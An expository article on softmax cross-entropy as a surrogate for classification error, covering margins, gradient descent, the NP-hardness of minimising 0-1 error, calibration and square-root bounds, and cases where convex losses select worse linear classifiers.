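# Cross-entropy as a stand-in for classification error, and whether minimising it maximises the margin

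## Classifiers, scores, and the two loss functions

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A spam filter has two classes, a program that files clothing photographs might have ten, and a language model, which picks the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a vocabulary, has tens of thousands. People judge a classifier by how often it is wrong, but they train it to minimise a smooth function called softmax cross-entropy. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) calls this function the "predominant choice" for classification. Cross-entropy is a surrogate loss, meaning a quantity that training minimises in place of the one that matters. Cross-entropy and the error rate measure different things, so one can fall a long way while the other stays the same.

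### Scores, errors and margins

Given an input x, a classifier computes a real number for each of K classes. These numbers, z_1 to z_K, are called scores, or logits, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The scores depend on x and on the parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts.

In a linear classifier, each class j has its own list of weights w_j and a constant b_j, and its score for an input x is z_j = w_j·x + b_j. Classifying greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels into ten classes takes 7,840 weights and 10 constants (*Softmax Regression*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning). A deep network passes the input through many layers first, but it also produces one score for each of the K classes and predicts the class with the largest score.

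Suppose there are N examples, and y_i is the correct class of example i. The 0-1 error is the share of the N examples whose predicted class is wrong. It gets its name because each example counts as 0 if the prediction is right and 1 if it is wrong. This share is called the training error on the examples used for training and the test error on fresh examples. Anyone who wants to use the classifier cares about the test error, but training can use only the training examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) call the difference between training error and test error the "generalization error".

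The margin of example i is the correct class's score minus the highest rival score:

m_i = z_(y_i) − max over j ≠ y_i of z_j

A prediction is correct when the margin is positive, wrong when it is negative, and tied when it is zero. With two classes, authors often label the classes +1 and −1 and use a single output whose sign gives the prediction. Lyu and Li (2019) do this in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* and define the margin as the label times the output. If the first class is labelled +1 and the output is z_1 − z_2, this is the same margin as before.

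The 0-1 error of one example is a step function of its margin, equal to 1 when the margin is negative and 0 when it is positive, so margins of 0.001 and 1,000 both give an error of 0. *Differentiable Zero-One Loss via Hypersimplex Projections* (2026) describes the resulting loss as discontinuous and non-differentiable, which rules out gradient-based training. Minimising it by other methods is computationally hard in general.

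### Softmax and cross-entropy

Getting a smooth loss out of the scores takes two steps. The softmax function first turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_j = e^(z_j) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

The results are positive, add up to 1, and are in the same order as the scores, so the most probable class is still the predicted one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score, for example, multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. The difference between two classes' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, or the log-odds, to which Dive into Deep Learning traces the word "logit".

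Cross-entropy is the average, over the examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the softmax gives to the correct class:

L(θ) = −(1/N) × the sum over i of log p_(y_i)

The logarithm comes from maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. If the examples are independent, the probability of seeing all N labels is the product of the N individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the minus sign turns maximising into minimising. The name comes from information theory, where the cross-entropy of two distributions is the average of −log of the second distribution's probabilities, for outcomes drawn from the first. Here the first distribution puts all its weight on the correct class, so the average is just the term for that class.

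The cross-entropy loss on an example is always above zero. It approaches zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. A confident mistake therefore has a much larger loss than a hesitant one, whereas the 0-1 error is 1 for both.

Writing the softmax out in full and dividing through by the correct class's term gives a second form of the loss on example i, which appears both in Fan and colleagues and in *ELM* (2022), a paper on data where some classes have few examples:

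log(1 + the sum over rivals j of e^(z_j − z_(y_i)))

Each term in the sum shrinks as the correct class's score rises relative to that rival's. With two classes there is only one rival, the exponent is minus the margin m, and the loss becomes the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)). It equals 0.693 at a margin of 0, 0.313 at 1 and 0.0067 at 5. For large negative margins it grows almost linearly, reaching 5.007 at −5. For large positive margins it is very nearly e^(−m), which is small but never zero.

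With three or more classes, the margin alone no longer determines the cross-entropy, because every incorrect class adds a term to the loss, while the margin depends only on the highest-scoring one. If the first class is correct, scores of (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both have a margin of 1, but the cross-entropy is 0.408 for the first set and 0.551 for the second.

### A worked example

The scores (2, 1, 0) have exponentials 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by that total gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier predicts the first class. If that is correct, the 0-1 error is 0, the margin is 2 − 1 = 1, and the cross-entropy is −log 0.665 = 0.408.

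Doubling the scores to (4, 2, 0) keeps their order, so the prediction doesn't change and the 0-1 error is still 0. But the classifier becomes more confident in that prediction. The probabilities are now 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, the margin rises to 2, and the cross-entropy drops to 0.143, about a third of what it was.

Doubling the scores lowers the cross-entropy only when the prediction is correct. The table shows the same two sets of scores with each of the three classes in turn as the correct one.

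| Correct class | 0-1 error | Margin at (2, 1, 0) | Cross-entropy at (2, 1, 0) | Cross-entropy at (4, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.408 | 0.143 |
| Second | 1 | −1 | 1.408 | 2.143 |
| Third | 1 | −2 | 2.408 | 4.143 |

Scaling up all of a classifier's scores lowers the cross-entropy on every example it classifies correctly, so if it makes no mistakes, the total loss keeps falling as the scores grow. If it makes some mistakes, the loss on those examples eventually rises by more than the loss on the others falls, and the total starts to increase.

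### Gradient descent

Training minimises cross-entropy by gradient descent or one of its variants. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), is the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes repeated small steps the other way:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. Networks have too many training examples to compute the full gradient at every step, so practitioners usually estimate it from a small random batch, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Theorists often study gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which θ moves along a continuous curve.

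An example with one parameter shows how training continues after the prediction is correct. Suppose there are two classes and a single example whose margin is the parameter w, so that the loss is log(1 + e^(−w)) and its slope is −1/(1 + e^w). At w = 0 the loss is 0.693 and the slope is −0.5. With a learning rate of 1, the first step moves w to 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.474. The slope there is −0.378, so the next step takes w to 0.878 and the loss to 0.348. The prediction is correct from the first step on, but the slope never reaches zero, so w keeps growing, ever more slowly, for as long as training runs.

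### Separable data and overparameterised models

Training data are separable if some setting of the model's parameters classifies every example correctly, so that every margin is positive. Separability depends on the model as well as the data, since a deep network may separate points that no linear classifier can. Data that a linear classifier can separate are called "linearly separable", and Fan and colleagues assume linear separability throughout their proofs. Lyu and Li make the corresponding assumption for networks, that the network reaches 100% accuracy on the training set at some point in training.

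When the training data are separable, the cross-entropy training loss of a linear classifier has no minimum at any finite setting of the parameters. Suppose a classifier gets every training example right, and multiply all its weights and constants by some c greater than 1. Every score and margin is then c times as large. No prediction changes, but the loss falls on every example, and it tends to zero as c grows without ever reaching it. This is true of every error-free linear classifier, so the limiting value of the loss cannot be used to compare them. The raw margin cannot be used either, because scaling can make it arbitrarily large. Theorists instead use a normalised margin, which divides the smallest training margin by a power of the parameters' overall size so that the effect of scaling cancels.

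A model is overparameterised if it has enough parameters to fit the training data in many different ways. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) gives a simple count for models that must reproduce exact target values. Each training example supplies one equation per output, and the problem is overparameterised when there are more parameters than equations. There can then be infinitely many exact solutions. The count is only a rough guide for classification, where a prediction is correct as long as the right class has the highest score, whatever the exact value of that score.

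One of the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained had more parameters than equations, even by the stricter count. It was a small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, with 1,649,402 parameters. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. One equation for each class of each image gives 500,000 equations, less than a third of the number of parameters.

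The network fitted all the training images, and with no data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or penalty on large weights it classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. When retrained with every training label replaced by a random one, it again reached zero training error, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The network could therefore fit labels unrelated to the images' content, so zero training error on its own is very weak evidence of low error on new data.

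Even with the correct labels, networks that make no training errors can differ widely in test accuracy. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, showed this by changing only the weights from which training started. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and plain SGD. From the usual random starting weights, it reached 100% training accuracy and 84.8% test accuracy. For the other starting point, they first trained the network on randomly labelled copies of the images with some pixels blanked out. After they switched to the correct labels, it again reached 100% training accuracy, but only 56.0% test accuracy. Across all their networks and datasets, test accuracy fell by up to 40%.

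They also ran a toy version that can be plotted, with a small network and two well-separated clouds of 50 points each. Starting from random weights, SGD found a boundary with close to the largest possible margin between the clouds. Starting from the weights fitted to random labels, it found a contorted boundary that still classified every point correctly but passed close to some of them.

The bad starting point is contrived. Liu and colleagues note that ordinary random starts tend to lead to about equally good classifiers, and that data augmentation and a penalty on large weights nearly closed the gap on CIFAR-10 (94.7% against 94.2%). But the experiment does show that error-free classifiers with the same architecture, on the same labels, can differ enormously, and that where training ends depends on more than the loss function. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning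 theory, Zhao (2026) lists the implicit preference that a training algorithm imposes as one of the field's organising questions.

Minimising cross-entropy in place of the 0-1 error raises two questions. The first is whether a low cross-entropy guarantees few mistakes, and how low it has to be. The second arises when cross-entropy keeps falling after the training error has reached zero. Of the many classifiers that make no mistakes on the training data, which one does further minimisation lead to, and is it the one with the largest margin?

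## Why the 0-1 error is not minimised directly

There are three separate problems with training a classifier by directly minimising the number of mistakes it makes, even though people judge it by that number. Explanations often confuse these problems. First, the 0-1 error has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Second, minimising it can be computationally hard. Third, the 0-1 error on the training data is zero for every classifier that fits those data, however badly that classifier does on new data.

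### No slope to follow

For example, a two-class classifier with a single weight w could take a number x, output x − w, and predict +1 when the output is positive and −1 when it is negative. Its four training examples are x = 1 and x = 2, labelled −1, and x = 4 and x = 5, labelled +1. The 0-1 error depends only on which of these four values are below w and which are above it.

| Weight w | 0-1 error |
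|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 to 2 | 1/4 |
| 2 to 4 | 0 |
| 4 to 5 | 1/4 |
| Above 5 | 1/2 |

The error is constant within each interval and jumps at the ends, so its slope is zero wherever the slope is defined. At w = 0.5 the classifier gets two examples wrong, but gradient descent leaves w unchanged because it subtracts the learning rate times zero. Trying a nearby value such as 0.6 doesn't help either, because the error there is the same.

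Cross-entropy has a slope of −0.35 at w = 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, the first step takes w to 0.85, and after the sixth step w has passed 2 and all four predictions are correct.

With millions of parameters, the 0-1 error also changes only when some example's margin changes sign, and it is flat everywhere else. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, gives the usual remedy of substituting a loss that isn't piecewise constant in the scores. An early example is the perceptron loss, from the 1950s, which is zero for a correct prediction and otherwise equals the highest score minus the correct class's score.

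Gradient descent doesn't work where the error is flat, though other kinds of search still can. With one weight, a computer can check all five intervals, but the number of regions to check grows very quickly with the number of weights. A linear classifier with ten weights and no constant can divide 100 examples into two classes in up to 3.8 trillion ways.

### Computational hardness

A better search algorithm doesn't solve the problem in general. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues proved this for halfspaces (two-class linear classifiers) in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2009). Their examples are lists of yes-or-no features, and the simple rules they consider are monomials, which require some features to be present and others absent, such as "contains 'prize' and does not contain 'invoice'".

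By the theorem, for any constant ε above zero, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that is right on a fraction 1/2 + ε of the examples, even when some monomial is right on a fraction 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, finding a halfspace that is 51% accurate is NP-hard even when a 99% accurate monomial exists. Every monomial is itself a halfspace ("x_1 and not x_2" is the same as x_1 − x_2 > 0.5), so an accurate halfspace exists and the difficulty lies entirely in finding it. The theorem is about as strong as it could be, because giving every example the more common label is right at least half the time.

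NP-hard means that a polynomial-time algorithm for this task would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The theorem therefore rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for the task only if P ≠ NP.

The proof starts from Label Cover, a puzzle in which the solver assigns labels to the points of a network to satisfy as many constraints as possible. Feldman and colleagues convert each puzzle into a set of training examples. If some labelling satisfies nearly all the constraints, a simple rule fits nearly all the examples. If every labelling violates nearly all the constraints, no halfspace does noticeably better than chance. To ensure this, they match the positive and negative examples on their first four moments (averages, variances and so on). A halfspace that spreads its weight over many features then can't separate the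 two kinds, while one that relies on a few features can be converted into a good labelling of the puzzle. Earlier proofs of this type assumed the unproved Unique Games Conjecture, but this one uses a version of Label Cover known to be NP-hard.

This is a worst-case result about specially constructed data. Feldman and colleagues point out that efficient algorithms exist for data that some halfspace fits perfectly, and for data whose labels have been flipped at random.

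Switching to cross-entropy doesn't get around the theorem. For a linear classifier cross-entropy is convex, so an algorithm can nearly minimise it in polynomial time. But unless P = NP, the resulting halfspace can't be reliably better than chance on the hard datasets. More generally, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2015) point out in *Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization* that a classifier found by minimising a convex surrogate can have a 0-1 error arbitrarily many times the best achievable.

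The theorem also covers only algorithms that output a halfspace, so a richer classifier might still match the best halfspace and be easier to find. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Sridharan (2010), in *Learning Kernel-Based Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss*, largely ruled this out. They let the algorithm output any classifier, and they made the target easier by replacing the step in the 0-1 error with a smooth curve or a ramp of maximum slope L, where a larger L approximates the step more closely. They showed that no algorithm can get within ε of the best halfspace softened in this way, on every data distribution, in time polynomial in L and 1/ε.

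Their result needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a certain lattice problem. The problem is to find the shortest nonzero sum of integer multiples of n given vectors, knowing that it is shorter than any such sum in another direction by a factor of about n^1.5. Klivans and Sherstov had already shown that, under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn a rule that labels a point positive only when k halfspaces all do, even from data without errors. For data that follow such a rule, either a constant answer or one of the k halfspaces beats chance by at least 1/(2k²). An efficient algorithm that matched the best halfspace would therefore find a classifier slightly better than chance. Boosting, which combines weak classifiers into an accurate one, could then learn the rule efficiently, which the assumption rules out.

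The lattice assumption has survived some recent scrutiny. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic reported finding no better attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice cryptosystem. This supports the assumption only indirectly, since those systems rest on related problems, not necessarily this one.

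P versus NP is still open, and Lance Fortnow doesn't expect AI to settle it soon (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time at least 2^(cn) on n variables for some constant c above zero, turned out to be false in October 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that beats every such bound, Anthropic's in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

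Neither hardness theorem above assumed the exponential time hypothesis, so its refutation doesn't affect them. Any hardness result that did assume it has lost its support, though its conclusion may still be true, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The refutation also doesn't make large problems easier in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

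### The same score for every error-free classifier

Minimising the 0-1 error is much easier when the data are linearly separable. If a linear classifier classifies every example correctly, its weights can be scaled up until each margin is at least 1. Finding such a classifier therefore means solving N linear inequalities in the weights, one per example, which linear programming can do in polynomial time.

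Training a neural network is NP-hard in the worst case, even with only one hidden layer. If some network separates the data with margin γ, BoostNet, an algorithm by Zhang, Lee and colleagues, will find a network that also separates the data, in time polynomial in the size of the data but exponential in 1/γ. In practice, overparameterised networks routinely fit their training data, as the small Inception network did even with random labels.

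For such networks, the main problem with the 0-1 error is that solutions of different quality can all bring it to zero. In the one-weight example, it is zero for every w between 2 and 4. At w = 2.01 the boundary almost touches the example at 2, and a new example of the same class at 2.1 would be misclassified. At w = 3 the boundary is halfway between the classes. The 0-1 error alone gives no basis for choosing 3 over 2.01, or for choosing between the two ResNet18 networks that Liu and colleagues trained from different starting points, which both had zero training error but differed widely in test accuracy.

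The perceptron loss has a slope whenever there is a mistake, but it doesn't distinguish between error-free classifiers. It is zero for all of them, so training on it in the one-weight example stops soon after w passes 2. Cross-entropy still has a slope there, and further steps take w towards 3. It settles at 3, the midpoint, because the four examples are symmetrical. It is harder to determine which error-free classifier cross-entropy leads to in general.

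### Direct methods in practice

The simplest way to reduce the 0-1 error without a gradient is coordinate search, which changes one weight at a time. As one weight varies, the error of a linear classifier on N training examples jumps at most N times, so finding the best value for that weight takes little computation. But the search can get stuck when two weights have to change together.

Suppose the output is w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2, and the training set consists of (−3, 1), labelled +1, and (−1, 3), labelled −1. Weights of (−1, −1) classify both points correctly. A search that reduces the 0-1 error by changing one weight at a time might start at (1, 1), where both predictions are wrong. It can correct the first by lowering w_1 to 0.3. From (0.3, 1), any change to a single weight that corrects the second prediction makes the first wrong, so the search stops at an error of 1/2. A gradient descent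 step on cross-entropy from the same point lowers both weights.

Random search avoids this trap but can need an enormous number of attempts. Zhang, Lee and colleagues analysed a method that draws random starting weights, optionally improves each draw, and keeps the set with the lowest error, measured by a ramp-shaped version of the 0-1 error with slope L. For 1,000 examples, ten weights and L = 1, their theorem requires about 2 × 10^24 draws to get within 0.1 of the best possible value with 95% probability. Making the ramp ten times as steep multiplies that number by a billion. These are worst-case guarantees, and optimising well from each start could require far fewer draws. BoostNet, which builds on the same methods, learned from noisy data to tell whether an odd number of five hidden features were present, a task on which standard backpropagation did no better than guessing.

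Smoothing the step into a sigmoid restores a gradient. On an example with margin m, the smoothed error is 1/(1 + e^(4Lm)), which has its steepest slope, L, at a margin of zero. It never exceeds 1, so a single mislabelled example can't dominate training as it can with cross-entropy. But the curve flattens out for badly misclassified examples as well as for safely correct ones, and it gets flatter there as it approaches the true step.

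In the one-weight example, starting from w = 0.5 with a learning rate of 1, the first step is 0.11 for a sigmoid with L = 1 and 0.35 for cross-entropy. With L = 10, the first step is about 0.00000002, and w takes roughly 1.2 million steps to reach the example at 1. The smoothed error also isn't convex, so gradient descent can settle in a poor local minimum.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoided the local minima by searching a larger class of classifiers in which the problem becomes convex. The method's complexity is exponential in L. For L = 3 and a tolerance of 0.1, their theorem requires more than 10^43 training examples, although they say the bound is far from tight and expect the method to need far fewer on many real problems.

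*Differentiable Zero-One Loss via Hypersimplex Projections* introduces a more practical attempt, the HyperSimplex loss. For each class, the method replaces the scores of all the examples in a batch with the nearest values that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the expected number of examples in that class. The loss is half the squared difference between those values and the true labels. The paper compares it with cross-entropy on a small image network, averaging five runs for each batch size.

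| Dataset | Batch size | Cross-entropy accuracy | HyperSimplex accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.85% | 89.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8,192 | 85.41% | 86.48% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 128 | 94.56% | 94.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8,192 | 93.38% | 94.15% |

HyperSimplex had the higher test accuracy at all seven batch sizes on both datasets, and 13 of the 14 differences were statistically significant at the 10% level. But the gains are small, and they are largest with very big batches, where both losses do worse. The figures are the best test accuracy reached during each run, which overstates the accuracy of both methods.

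It isn't clear that the gains come from being closer to the 0-1 error. The paper itself suggests that the constraint on the outputs acts as a regulariser, which discourages overfitting. Some of the flatness also remains, because any value that reaches exactly 0 or 1 has zero gradient, even if it is wrong. An example that the network confidently misclassifies can therefore contribute nothing to an update.

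Some methods that aim to minimise the 0-1 error still use cross-entropy in training. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) describes training networks to minimise a guaranteed upper bound on their error on new data. To get a usable gradient, it replaces the 0-1 error in the bound with cross-entropy times a constant, estimated from the recent ratio of the two. This improved the guarantee for the 0-1 error and worsened the one for cross-entropy.

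## What a low cross-entropy says about the 0-1 error

### The log 2 bound

Cross-entropy puts a ceiling on the 0-1 error. When a classifier gets an example wrong, some rival class scores at least as high as the correct one, so the softmax gives the correct class a probability of at most 1/2. The loss on that example is then at least log 2, or 0.693. Since no example has a negative loss, the total over N examples is at least 0.693 times the number of mistakes. Dividing by N gives

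0-1 error ≤ L / log 2 ≈ 1.44 L

If the average cross-entropy is 0.1, the error is therefore at most 14.4%. Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins*, use the same argument for other two-class losses, replacing log 2 with the value of the loss at a margin of zero.

If the summed training loss is below log 2, there are no training errors, because a single mistake would add at least log 2 to the sum. For 50,000 training images, this means an average loss below about 0.000014. The training loss limits only the training error, but the same bound holds for any set of examples, so the cross-entropy on test data limits the test error.

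The 0-1 error does not bound the cross-entropy from above, and a classifier that makes fewer mistakes can have a higher loss. Suppose one two-class classifier gets all of 100 examples right, each with a margin of 0.1, for an average loss of 0.644. A second gets 90 right with a margin of 5 and ten wrong with a margin of −1, for an average loss of 0.137. With ten classes, an error-free classifier can have a loss of almost log 10, or 2.30, if it gives every correct class a probability barely above 1/10.

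The bound is also weak when the labels are noisy. If 90% of the examples have the label +1 and the inputs carry no information about the label, the best classifier always predicts +1 and is wrong 10% of the time. The lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.325, which comes from giving +1 a probability of 0.9. Dividing by log 2 gives an upper bound of 47% on the error, nearly five times the actual error. A better comparison subtracts the part of the loss that no classifier could avoid.

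### Calibration

Let η(x) be the probability that an example with input x has the label +1. The Bayes classifier predicts whichever label is more probable at each x, and no classifier has a lower expected error. A classifier's excess error is its expected 0-1 error minus that of the Bayes classifier. Its excess loss is its expected cross-entropy minus the lowest value that any function of x can reach.

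Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, give three reasons why a trained classifier may have a higher error than the Bayes classifier: the training data are finite, the model may be too limited to represent a good classifier, and training minimises a surrogate loss instead of the 0-1 loss. To isolate the effect of the surrogate loss, they assume unlimited data and a model that can produce any output at any input.

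With that much freedom, each input is a separate problem. If the classifier outputs f at an input where the probability of +1 is η, the expected logistic loss there is

η log(1 + e^(−f)) + (1 − η) log(1 + e^f)

The classifier gives +1 the probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). The slope of the expected loss with respect to f is q − η, so the loss is lowest when q equals η, the true probability of +1. The best output f is therefore the true log-odds, log(η/(1 − η)), which is positive when +1 is the more probable label and negative when −1 is. Minimising the loss at every input thus recovers the true probabilities and the Bayes classifier's predictions.

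A loss can lead to the right predictions without recovering the probabilities. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, contrasts logistic loss with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which support vector machines use. The output that minimises the expected hinge loss is +1 if η is above 1/2 and −1 if it is below. That is the right prediction, but the output is the same for η = 0.51 and η = 0.99, so it does not indicate confidence.

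Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if, wherever η differs from 1/2, every output with the wrong sign has a strictly higher expected loss than the best output. This is the weakest condition that guarantees the excess error goes to zero whenever the excess loss does. A convex loss is calibrated exactly when its derivative at a margin of zero exists and is negative. That derivative is −1/2 for logistic loss and −1 for hinge loss. Squared loss, (1 − m)², is calibrated too, so calibration is no reason to prefer cross-entropy to it.

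A kink at zero is enough to break the property. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2m) for negative margins and e^(−m) for positive ones. Like logistic loss, it is convex and always decreasing. But if the less probable label has a probability above 1/3, the expected loss is lowest at an output of exactly zero, so the output doesn't show which label is more probable.

### The square-root bound

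In practice training only gets close to the minimum, so it matters how quickly the excess error shrinks with the excess loss. For two classes, Zhang proved that

excess error ≤ √(2 × excess loss)

The proof compares the two quantities at a single input and then averages over inputs. If the classifier predicts the more probable label at x, its excess error there is zero. If it predicts the other label, its error probability is the larger of η and 1 − η instead of the smaller, so its excess error is |2η − 1|.

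The excess logistic loss at x is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

η log(η/q) + (1 − η) log((1 − η)/(1 − q))

The excess loss is never less than 2(η − q)². When the prediction is wrong, q and η are on opposite sides of 1/2 (or q is exactly 1/2), so q is at least as far from η as 1/2 is. The excess loss is then at least 2(η − 1/2)² = (2η − 1)²/2, which is half the square of the excess error. The inequality still holds after averaging over inputs, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares.

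Because of the square root, the excess loss must be very small to guarantee a small excess error. An excess loss of 0.02 guarantees only that the excess error is at most 20 percentage points. To guarantee at most one percentage point, the excess loss must be no more than 0.00005.

The bound can't be improved much in general. Suppose η is 0.55 at every input and the classifier's output is just below zero, so it always predicts −1. Its error is 55% and the lowest possible is 45%, so its excess error is 0.1. Its excess loss is 0.0050, which gives a bound of 0.1001 on the excess error. Choosing the wrong label adds very little to the cross-entropy when the two labels are almost equally likely.

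Inputs with η near 1/2 may be rare. If one label has a probability of at least 90% at every input, then |2η − 1| is always at least 0.8, and the same proof shows that the excess error is at most 2.5 times the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.02 then allows at most 5 percentage points of excess error instead of 20. Bartlett and colleagues prove a general version, in which the bound tightens steadily from a square root to a linear function of the excess loss as such inputs become rarer. The tighter bound holds without any change to the training method.

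### More than two classes

With K classes, the expected cross-entropy at an input is still lowest when the softmax probabilities equal the true class probabilities, so the class with the highest score is then the most probable one. The bound is also unchanged at √(2 × excess loss), with no factor that grows with K. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) proved this in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* as a special case of a more general theorem.

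Some other losses lose their guarantee when there are more than two classes. *Statistical Analysis of Some Multi-Category Large Margin Classification Methods* (Zhang, 2004) sets out conditions under which minimising a multi-class loss leads to the best predictions. Crammer and Singer's popular multi-class hinge loss, which applies max(0, 1 − m) to the multi-class margin m, lacks the guarantee.

Suppose three classes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 at some input. If all three scores are equal, every margin is zero and the expected hinge loss is 1. Scores of (1, 0, 0) predict the most probable class, but the loss is then 0 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6, an average of 1.2. Whenever no class has a probability above 1/2, no set of scores gives a lower expected hinge loss than equal scores. With two classes, this happens only when η = 1/2.

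The failure is specific to this way of extending the hinge loss. A version by Lee, Lin and Wahba adds up a hinge term for each incorrect class and requires the scores to sum to zero. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) reports that, for this version, the excess error is at most the excess loss when the sum-to-zero requirement is the only restriction on the model.

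### When the model is too limited

Calibration assumes that the classifier's output can be set independently at each input, but changing a weight in a real model changes its outputs at many inputs. Minimising cross-entropy may therefore make several correct predictions wrong if that makes one wrong prediction much less confident.

A two-class predictor has a single weight w, outputs wx, and is trained on four examples. Three are at x = 1 with the label +1, and one is at x = 10 with the label −1. Any positive w gets the first three right and the last one wrong, so the 0-1 error is 1/4. Any negative w does the reverse, so the error is 3/4.

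The average logistic loss is

(3 log(1 + e^(−w)) + log(1 + e^(10w))) / 4

| Weight w | 0-1 error | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/4 | 0.812 |
| −0.16 | 3/4 | 0.628 |
| −1 | 3/4 | 0.985 |

The loss has its minimum near w = −0.16, where the classifier makes three mistakes. The outputs at x = 1 are only −0.16, so each mistake adds about 0.78 to the loss. A positive w makes just one mistake, at x = 10, but the output there is ten times as large as the others, so the loss from that mistake grows quickly as w increases. Every positive w has a higher loss than w = 0.

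The conflict comes from the model rather than the data. Adding a constant to the model would remove it, because the output 5 − x classifies all four examples correctly.

Even when choosing between two fixed models, minimising cross-entropy can select the one with the higher 0-1 error. Zhang imagines a coin that lands heads 99.9% of the time. One model gives heads a probability of 1, and the other gives it a probability of 0.1. The first model has an error rate of 0.1%, compared with 99.9% for the second. But a single tail makes the first model's cross-entropy infinite, so minimising cross-entropy selects the second.

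For linear classifiers, no convex loss avoids the problem. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) shows that for any convex loss and any error rate ν above zero, there are data on which the best linear classifier has an error of at most ν, while the one that minimises the loss has an error arbitrarily close to 1. The paper's examples are points on a line. Almost all are very close to zero, with positive points labelled +1 and negative points labelled −1. The remaining fraction ν are far away, at −1 and 1, with the labels reversed.

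With ν = 1% and the nearby points at a distance of 0.01, minimising logistic loss already misclassifies 99% of the points. At w = 0, the nearby points pull the weight upwards with a total force proportional to 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and the distant ones pull it downwards with a force proportional to 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The downward force is larger, so the minimiser has a negative weight and misclassifies the nearby points. Some failure of this kind was to be expected, because finding a good linear classifier is NP-hard.

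The construction depends on the well-classified points being close to the boundary, so Ben-David and colleagues next assumed that a good classifier keeps most points away from it. The inputs have length at most 1, and some weight vector of length at most B gives all but a fraction ν of the examples a margin of at least 1, which places them at least 1/B from the boundary. Then the minimiser of the hinge loss has an error of at most ν(B + 1). As long as ν(B + 1) is below 1, no convex loss can improve on this bound by more than a factor of 2 in the worst case.

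The worst-case error grows at least in proportion to B² for squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m)², and at least exponentially in B for exponential loss, e^(−m). With ν = 0.1% and B = 10, minimising hinge loss gives an error of at most 1.1%, while minimising exponential loss can give 12.5% or more. For logistic loss, Ben-David and colleagues prove only a lower bound, which grows in proportion to B, as it does for hinge loss. The ranking reflects how steeply each loss rises for badly misclassified examples. Logistic and hinge loss rise linearly, so a few distant outliers have less influence than they do under the other two losses.

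Frei and colleagues prove the missing upper bound for logistic loss, and a guarantee for data without a clear gap between the classes. They study gradient descent on logistic or hinge loss, with unrestricted label errors, and compare its error with OPT, the error of the best linear classifier. If every input is at least a distance γ from the best classifier's boundary, gradient descent reaches an error of about OPT/γ, up to logarithmic factors. If the inputs follow a well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian, it reaches about √OPT, which is roughly 10% when OPT is 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

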